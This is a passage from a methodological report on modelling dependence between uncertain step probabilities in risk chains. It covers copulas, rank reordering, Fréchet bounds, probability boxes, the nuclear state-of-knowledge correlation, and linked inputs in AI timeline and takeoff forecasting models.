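Whole-row combination works only if at least one person has answered every step. If chip engineers answered whether powerful AI becomes affordable and security specialists answered the question about containing it, no row is complete. Ranges cause a similar problem. Dana, the invented forecaster who thought alignment was either hard or easy, gave a range of 10% to 70% for each of two steps, and drawing from each range separately loses the link between them. In both cases the analyst has a distribution for each step but has to supply the dependence between steps.

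A copula is a function that joins separate marginal distributions (the distribution of each quantity taken alone) into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence. Analysts don't need one when every forecaster has given a single number for every step. Each forecaster's row of answers already contains the links between steps, and a copula would only approximate them.

The dependence here is between uncertain probabilities, not between events. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, call the first "upper-level" and the second "lower-level" dependence. Conditional wording deals only with lower-level dependence, and Miralles-Dolz and colleagues note that analysts generally assume the uncertain probabilities are independent.

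### Drawing linked values

The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution can be written as a function of its marginal distributions:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

F₁(x₁) is the probability that the first quantity is at most x₁, and likewise for the others. F is the probability that every quantity is at most its own x value, and C is the copula. C takes only percentiles as inputs, so an analyst can choose the distribution for each step first and the dependence between the steps afterwards.

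For example, the chance that two quantities are both below their medians is C(0.5, 0.5). If they are independent, C(u, v) = uv and the chance is 25%. If they always rise and fall together, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v, so the chance is 50%. If one always rises when the other falls, the chance is zero.

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which has the same pattern of dependence as the normal distribution. Clemen and Reilly describe how to simulate it. The example below follows one draw for Dana, assuming that every value from 10% to 70% is equally likely for each of her two steps.

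1. Choose a marginal distribution for each step.
2. Choose a rank correlation for each pair of steps, here 0.5. This measures how well the order of one set of values matches the order of the other, and it doesn't depend on the marginals.
3. Convert each rank correlation ρ into an ordinary correlation r between normal variables, using r = 2 sin(πρ/6). Here r is 0.518.
4. Draw normal numbers with that correlation. For two steps, draw independent numbers z and e, use z for step 1 and use rz + √(1 − r²)e for step 2. If z is 1 and e is −0.5, the two numbers are 1 and 0.09.
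5. Convert each number to its percentile in the normal distribution, here the 84th and the 54th.
6. Find the value at that percentile in the step's own marginal distribution, here 60% and 42%. Their product is 25%.
7. Repeat thousands of times.

Over many draws, the mean product is 17.5%, compared with 16% if the steps are independent. Perfect correlation would raise it only to 19%, but Dana's view implies 25% because it has two peaks, at 10% and 70%, while the even spread puts most of the weight in between. So the analyst has to get the marginals right as well as the correlation. Giving a range without the shape of the distribution can cause as much error as leaving out the correlation.

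Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published an alternative in 1982 that needs no formula for the marginals. The analyst draws a column of values for each step independently, then fills a second table of the same size with random numbers that have the desired correlation. Finally, the analyst reorders each column of draws to match the order of the numbers in the second table, so the smallest draw goes where the smallest random number is, and so on. Here is an invented example with five draws per step.

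| Ranks in the second table | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 2, 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 3, 4 | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| 4, 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 5, 5 | 90% | 80% | 72% |

These ranks have a correlation of 0.8. The mean product is 26.8%, while the product of the column averages is 20.7%. As in the shuffle test, every value appears exactly once, so the column averages don't change, but the analyst chooses the order instead of leaving it to chance. The method suits values that come from another program or from data. However, it usually takes its second table from a normal distribution, so it has most of the weaknesses of the Gaussian copula.

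### How much the correlation matters

Suppose the probability of each of two steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each probability has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so by the covariance formula the mean of their product is 0.25 + 0.16r, where r is their correlation.

| Correlation | Both 90% | Both 10% | One of each | Mean product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9% |
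| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 41% |

The three whole-number correlations reproduce the figures for the two forecasters at the start of the report.

The r in this formula is the correlation between the step probabilities, which can differ from the correlation an analyst enters into a program. If the analyst gives a Gaussian copula a normal correlation of 0.5, the correlation between these two-valued steps is only 0.33 and the mean product is 30%. A mean product of 33% requires a normal correlation of 0.71. An analyst who confuses the two correlations can catch the mistake in a minute by checking the correlation of the final draws.

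The spread of the results is easier to work out on the log scale. If the log of each of n steps has variance s², and every pair of logs has correlation r, the variance of the sum is

n s² (1 + (n − 1)r).

The n steps together contribute n s², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes r s². Suppose there are six steps, and one standard deviation for each is a factor of two in either direction.

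| Correlation between every pair | One standard deviation of the product |
|---|---|
| 0 | a factor of 5.5 |
| 0.2 | a factor of 11 |
| 0.5 | a factor of 24 |
| 1 | a factor of 64 |

A correlation of 0.2, too small for a test on 42 respondents to detect reliably, doubles the factor. Because a variance can't be negative, the pairwise correlations among six steps can't all be below −0.2.

### Where a single correlation figure fails

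Very different joint distributions can have the same marginals and the same correlations. Suppose three steps are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and every pair has a correlation of zero. If the steps are independent, the mean product is 12.5%. If instead the number of steps at 90% is always odd, with the four possible patterns equally likely, each step is still at 90% half the time and every pair is still independent, but the mean product is 18.9%. If the number is always even, again with four equally likely patterns, the mean product is 6.1%.

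The correlations are zero in all three cases, yet the largest mean is three times the smallest. A Gaussian copula with these correlations gives 12.5% in each case. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) conclude more generally, in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, that an analyst can learn rather little about how two quantities are related from a correlation coefficient without also knowing the form of the relationship.

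The relationship may also reverse partway along the scale. An optimist, who would be surprised if step 3 turned out to be true, and a pessimist might both answer 90% to step 4, while people in the middle answer 50%. The correlation could then be close to zero although the answers are strongly related. Clemen and Reilly say that their method can't represent U-shaped relationships like this, and suggest transforming one of the quantities first, for instance by using its distance from the middle.

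The Gaussian copula also makes extreme values coincide too rarely if they have a common cause. The shortfall can be measured against a model with the same rank correlation, 0.48, in which a common cause forces both quantities to the same percentile in 48% of runs and they are independent in the rest.

| If one quantity is in its | Chance the other is too, Gaussian copula | Chance the other is too, common cause |
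|---|---|---|
| top 5% | 24% | 51% |
| top 1% | 13% | 49% |
| top 0.1% | 5% | 48% |

Under the Gaussian copula, the link between two quantities fades away as their values become more extreme, unless the correlation is perfect. This is why Bamber and colleagues modelled the tendency of extremes to occur together in their study of ice sheets. This tendency matters most for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of cyberattacks and the damage from each, and less for two steps already near 100%, which have little room to be extreme.

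The correlations in a guessed table can also contradict one another, which software prevented in the Meuse study. If steps 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do steps 2 and 3, then the correlation between steps 1 and 3 must be at least 0.62. In their airline example, Clemen and Reilly found that five of the 81 tables they tried were impossible. They warn that a table close to impossible can make the results look more precise than they are.

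Software often repairs an impossible table automatically, for example by shrinking all the correlations until they are consistent with one another. With correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 among three steps, this would lower both 0.9s to about 0.7. The analyst should find out which correlations the program changed and ask the experts about those again.

### Vine copulas and Bayesian networks

Vine copulas avoid impossible tables by building the joint distribution from pairs. For three steps, the analyst links step 1 to step 2 and step 2 to step 3, then chooses how steps 1 and 3 are related once step 2 is known. With the two correlations of 0.9 above, that last link can take any value from −1 to 1, which gives steps 1 and 3 an overall correlation between 0.62 and 1. Each pair can also have its own type of copula, so one link can include joint extremes while another doesn't.

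The drawback is that experts must answer many difficult questions. Six steps require estimates for 15 pairs, and the last is the link between two steps once the other four are known. Few experts could estimate that link with any confidence. An analyst without much data could set the later links to zero and state that assumption.

A Bayesian network represents the reasons for the dependence. Arrows from "alignment is hard" to two steps of a chain show that both depend on it, and the analyst can then use information about one step to update the estimate for the other. This again requires many questions, since a yes-or-no event that depends on five others needs 32 conditional probabilities. Networks can also be combined with copulas, as in the study of the Meuse's tributaries.

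Clemen and Reilly see copulas as a supplement to conditional probabilities. They think conditional questions may be better when there are only a few possible outcomes and the expert understands what causes what, as with a reactor in which several subsystems might fail before the containment does. A chain about AI is similar, so a copula is usually best added to the chain to link people's uncertainty about the conditional probabilities.

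These tools are known in the field of AI risk but seem little used. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend both copulas and Bayesian networks, and say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between the probabilities of different events. One exception is *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), which shows how to model AI risk with copulas and simulation. It also proposes borrowing distributions from similar phenomena, because data on harm from AI are scarce.

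### Limits when the dependence is unknown

If nobody knows how the steps are related, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest possible results. Maurice Fréchet worked out these limits for events in 1935. The chance that n events all happen is at most the smallest of their probabilities. It is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

For three events with an 80% chance each, the chance that all three happen is between 40% and 80%. Each event fails to happen 20% of the time, so at least one fails in 60% of cases if the failures never overlap, and in 20% if they always coincide. If the events are independent, the chance that all three happen is 51.2%, which is nearer the bottom of the range.

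These limits apply when people have estimated each event without supposing that the others had happened. If each estimate is conditional on all the earlier steps, the product is exact. But if three specialists each gave the unconditional chance of one step, their answers imply only that the chance of all three is between 40% and 80%.

With more steps or lower probabilities, the limits soon become too wide to be useful. For six events at 60% each, the probability that all six happen can be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Assuming independence gives 4.7%, and an analyst who publishes that figure is relying almost entirely on that assumption.

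Miralles-Dolz and colleagues illustrate this with a standard engineering example, a pressure tank with a relay, switches and a timer meant to keep it from bursting. They gave each part a range of failure probabilities and calculated the tank's chance of failure under three assumptions.

| Assumption about the events | Tank failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Partial knowledge of the dependence | 2.9 to 6.6 |
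| Dependence unknown | 2.5 to 19.1 |

Dropping the assumption of independence hardly changes the lower limit but makes the upper one almost five times higher. This is typical of safety systems that rely on several parts not failing together.

Modelling dependence with ordinary correlations can produce impossible probabilities. Two events with probabilities of 30% and 20% can't have a correlation of −1, because the less likely one would have to happen whenever the other didn't. Their correlation has to lie between −0.33 and 0.76. An analyst who enters −1 into the usual formula gets a −12% chance that both happen.

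Similar limits apply to an answer table when the analyst has the columns but not the rows. Suppose Carlsmith had published his ten reviewers' answers to each step in scrambled order. Sorting every column from highest to lowest and multiplying across gives the highest mean that any pairing of the answers could produce, 16.2%. No pairing could give a mean below 1.4%, the geometric mean of the ten products, because the geometric mean is the same for every pairing and an arithmetic mean is never lower than it. The true whole-row mean of 10.6% and the mixed mean of 5.6% both lie well inside this range, so an analyst with only the columns could not have told which was right.

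**Probability boxes.** Bounding also works for a whole distribution. A probability box, or p-box, bounds an unknown distribution between two curves, which give the lowest and highest possible chance that the quantity is at or below each value. *Probability Bound Analysis* (Iskandar, 2021) gives formulas for drawing the box from a few facts, such as the minimum, maximum and mean.

Bates's composite worlds have risks between 0% and 100%, with a mean of 9.65%. If we knew only that, the share of worlds with a risk of 3% or less could be anywhere from 0% to 93%. The upper limit is (1 − 0.0965)/(1 − 0.03), the same calculation that gave the 86% limit for a single forecaster. The share with a risk of 50% or more could be at most 19%. In Bates's simulation, just over half of the worlds had a risk of 3% or less, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Also knowing the median or the standard deviation,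 for example, would narrow these ranges.

Boxes are useful when an expert has given only a minimum and a maximum. Many programs would turn these into a bell-shaped curve that the expert never described. But Iskandar also assumes that the quantities in a model are independent, so using boxes for the separate steps doesn't remove the need to think about how the steps are linked.

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also allow for unknown dependence. In a second version of the tank example, they described the relays' failure probabilities with boxes and calculated how likely the tank was to meet a limit of ten failures per 100,000. The probability was at least 96.9% if the events were independent, at least 88% with partial knowledge of the dependence, and anywhere from 0% to 100% with none. The last range is valid but doesn't help in deciding whether to use the tank. It does show an engineer that the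 next step should be to study how the parts fail together, rather than to measure each part more precisely.

Ferson and colleagues point out that if one of two quantities is known only as an interval, how it depends on the other usually doesn't matter. If a step's probability could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, its product with another quantity lies between 20% and 40% of that quantity, however the two are related.

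### One uncertain failure rate for many parts

George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described the same problem in nuclear engineering in 1981, decades before anyone mixed forecasts about AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now calls it the state-of-knowledge correlation in its guidance.

Suppose a reactor has two identical valves, and engineers estimate their failure probability from the same records. Their best estimate is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the true figure is higher than they think, it is higher for both valves. Squaring the mean gives a 0.0001 chance that both fail, which is five times too low. The correct figure is the mean of the square. By the covariance formula with two identical columns, this equals the square of the mean plus the variance, or 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005.

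As with the earlier pair of pumps, this can happen without either valve affecting the other. Shared causes such as a fire or a flood are a separate problem, and Ferson and colleagues say they can often contribute more to the risk than random hardware failures. A reactor model has to include both.

The remedy is to draw the uncertain failure probability once in each run of the simulation and use that value for every part whose estimate comes from the same data. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives this instruction to companies that submit risk assessments to the NRC. Most of the NRC's limits apply to the mean risk, so an error in the mean can affect whether a plant meets them.

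In an example with numbers from the 1981 paper, two valves each have a mean failure probability of 0.0015. Drawing the two probabilities independently gives a mean chance of about 2.3 in a million that both valves fail, while drawing one shared value gives 6 in a million, or 2.7 times as much. Independent draws also make the variance 51 times too low, so an analyst who used them would understate both the risk and the uncertainty about it.

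The error can also remove accidents from a model. A reactor model may contain a huge number of failure combinations that would damage the core, so analysts drop those below some cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. Drouin and colleagues warn that a combination of similar parts may fall below the cut-off only because the analyst treated the parts as independent. A later simulation can't bring it back, even with correct draws.

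How much this matters depends on how uncertain the failure rates are and how many of the dangerous combinations contain similar parts. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the US electricity industry's research institute, estimates when the correlation would change the total risk by 10%. In the table, uncertainty is the ratio of a failure rate's 95th percentile to its median.

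| Uncertainty in the failure rate | Share of risk from pairs of similar parts | Share of risk from sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 18% | about 3% |
| 5 times | about 8% | about 1% |
| 10 times | about 2% | much less than 1% |

With a tenfold uncertainty, the total changes by 10% even if only 2% of the risk comes from pairs of similar parts. In the reactor models EPRI surveyed, the effect on the total risk of core damage was usually under 10%. It can be much larger for particular accidents, such as several similar valves rupturing at once. The effect shrinks as plants collect separate data for different groups of parts.

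Ten percent is small compared with the 79% gap in Bates's survey, probably because most accident sequences in a reactor combine different types of equipment, whose failure rates come from different records. In a chain about AI, the difficulty of alignment corresponds to the shared failure rate, but nobody has records from which to estimate it.

### Linked draws in AI forecasting models

Models of when powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve also run Monte Carlo simulations over many uncertain inputs. Most of these inputs come from the judgement of one person or a small team, so the models don't usually mix different people's answers. The question for these models is whether the simulation preserves the dependence between one person's uncertainties.

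The best-known early example is Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the version Epoch's staff programmed. The results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, reports simulations whose inputs come from Davidson's own beliefs. Each run calculates every date from one set of inputs, so the dates within a run are consistent with each other.

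In the published results, the median year in which AI can automate 20% of the economy is 2038, and the median year for 100% is 2043, five years later. But the median time between the two is only 2.9 years, because the model works out the gap within each run before taking the median. If the two dates were instead drawn separately from their published distributions, at least a tenth of the pairs would impossibly put full automation years before 20% automation, because full automation comes by about 2033 in a fifth of the runs and 20% automation comes after 2038 in half of them.

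The AI Futures Model, from the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, links its stages in the same way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes three stages: AI automates coding, then learns to choose research directions as well as the best human researchers (the forecasters call this "research taste"), then improves itself without human help. The model uses the same formulas for all three. How quickly research taste improves affects both the second and third stages, so both are short in a run where it improves quickly.

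An invented example shows how much this could change a forecast. Suppose each of these two stages is equally likely to take one year or four, and the pace of improvement in research taste determines both lengths. The chance that they take less than three years in total is 50%, but a program that drew the two lengths separately would give 25%. Drawing the pace once and using it for both stages, which is the nuclear engineers' remedy, would give the correct 50%.

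The forecasters also keep each person's inputs separate. Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, reports the model's output with his own settings and then his adjustments to it. For example, the model's median for fully automated coding with his settings was late 2030, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

Stages can share an input without that input being linked to any other, but some inputs may well depend on the same belief. In the AI Futures Model, the fastest takeoffs usually require research taste to improve quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Someone who thinks AI research is generally easy would expect both inputs to favour a fast takeoff. Someone who thinks taste improves quickly only in fields where the easy ideas are running out would expect them to offset each other. Linking the inputs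 in the first way makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs more likely than drawing them independently, and linking them in the second way makes both less likely.

A forecaster can include such a link by adding a rank correlation between the two inputs, or by adding the shared belief to the model as a separate input. If the forecaster published the draws as a table, with one row per run and one column per input, readers could check which links the simulation contains. They could also reorder a column, as Iman and Conover did, and rerun the model to see how much the forecast depends on a link the forecaster left out.
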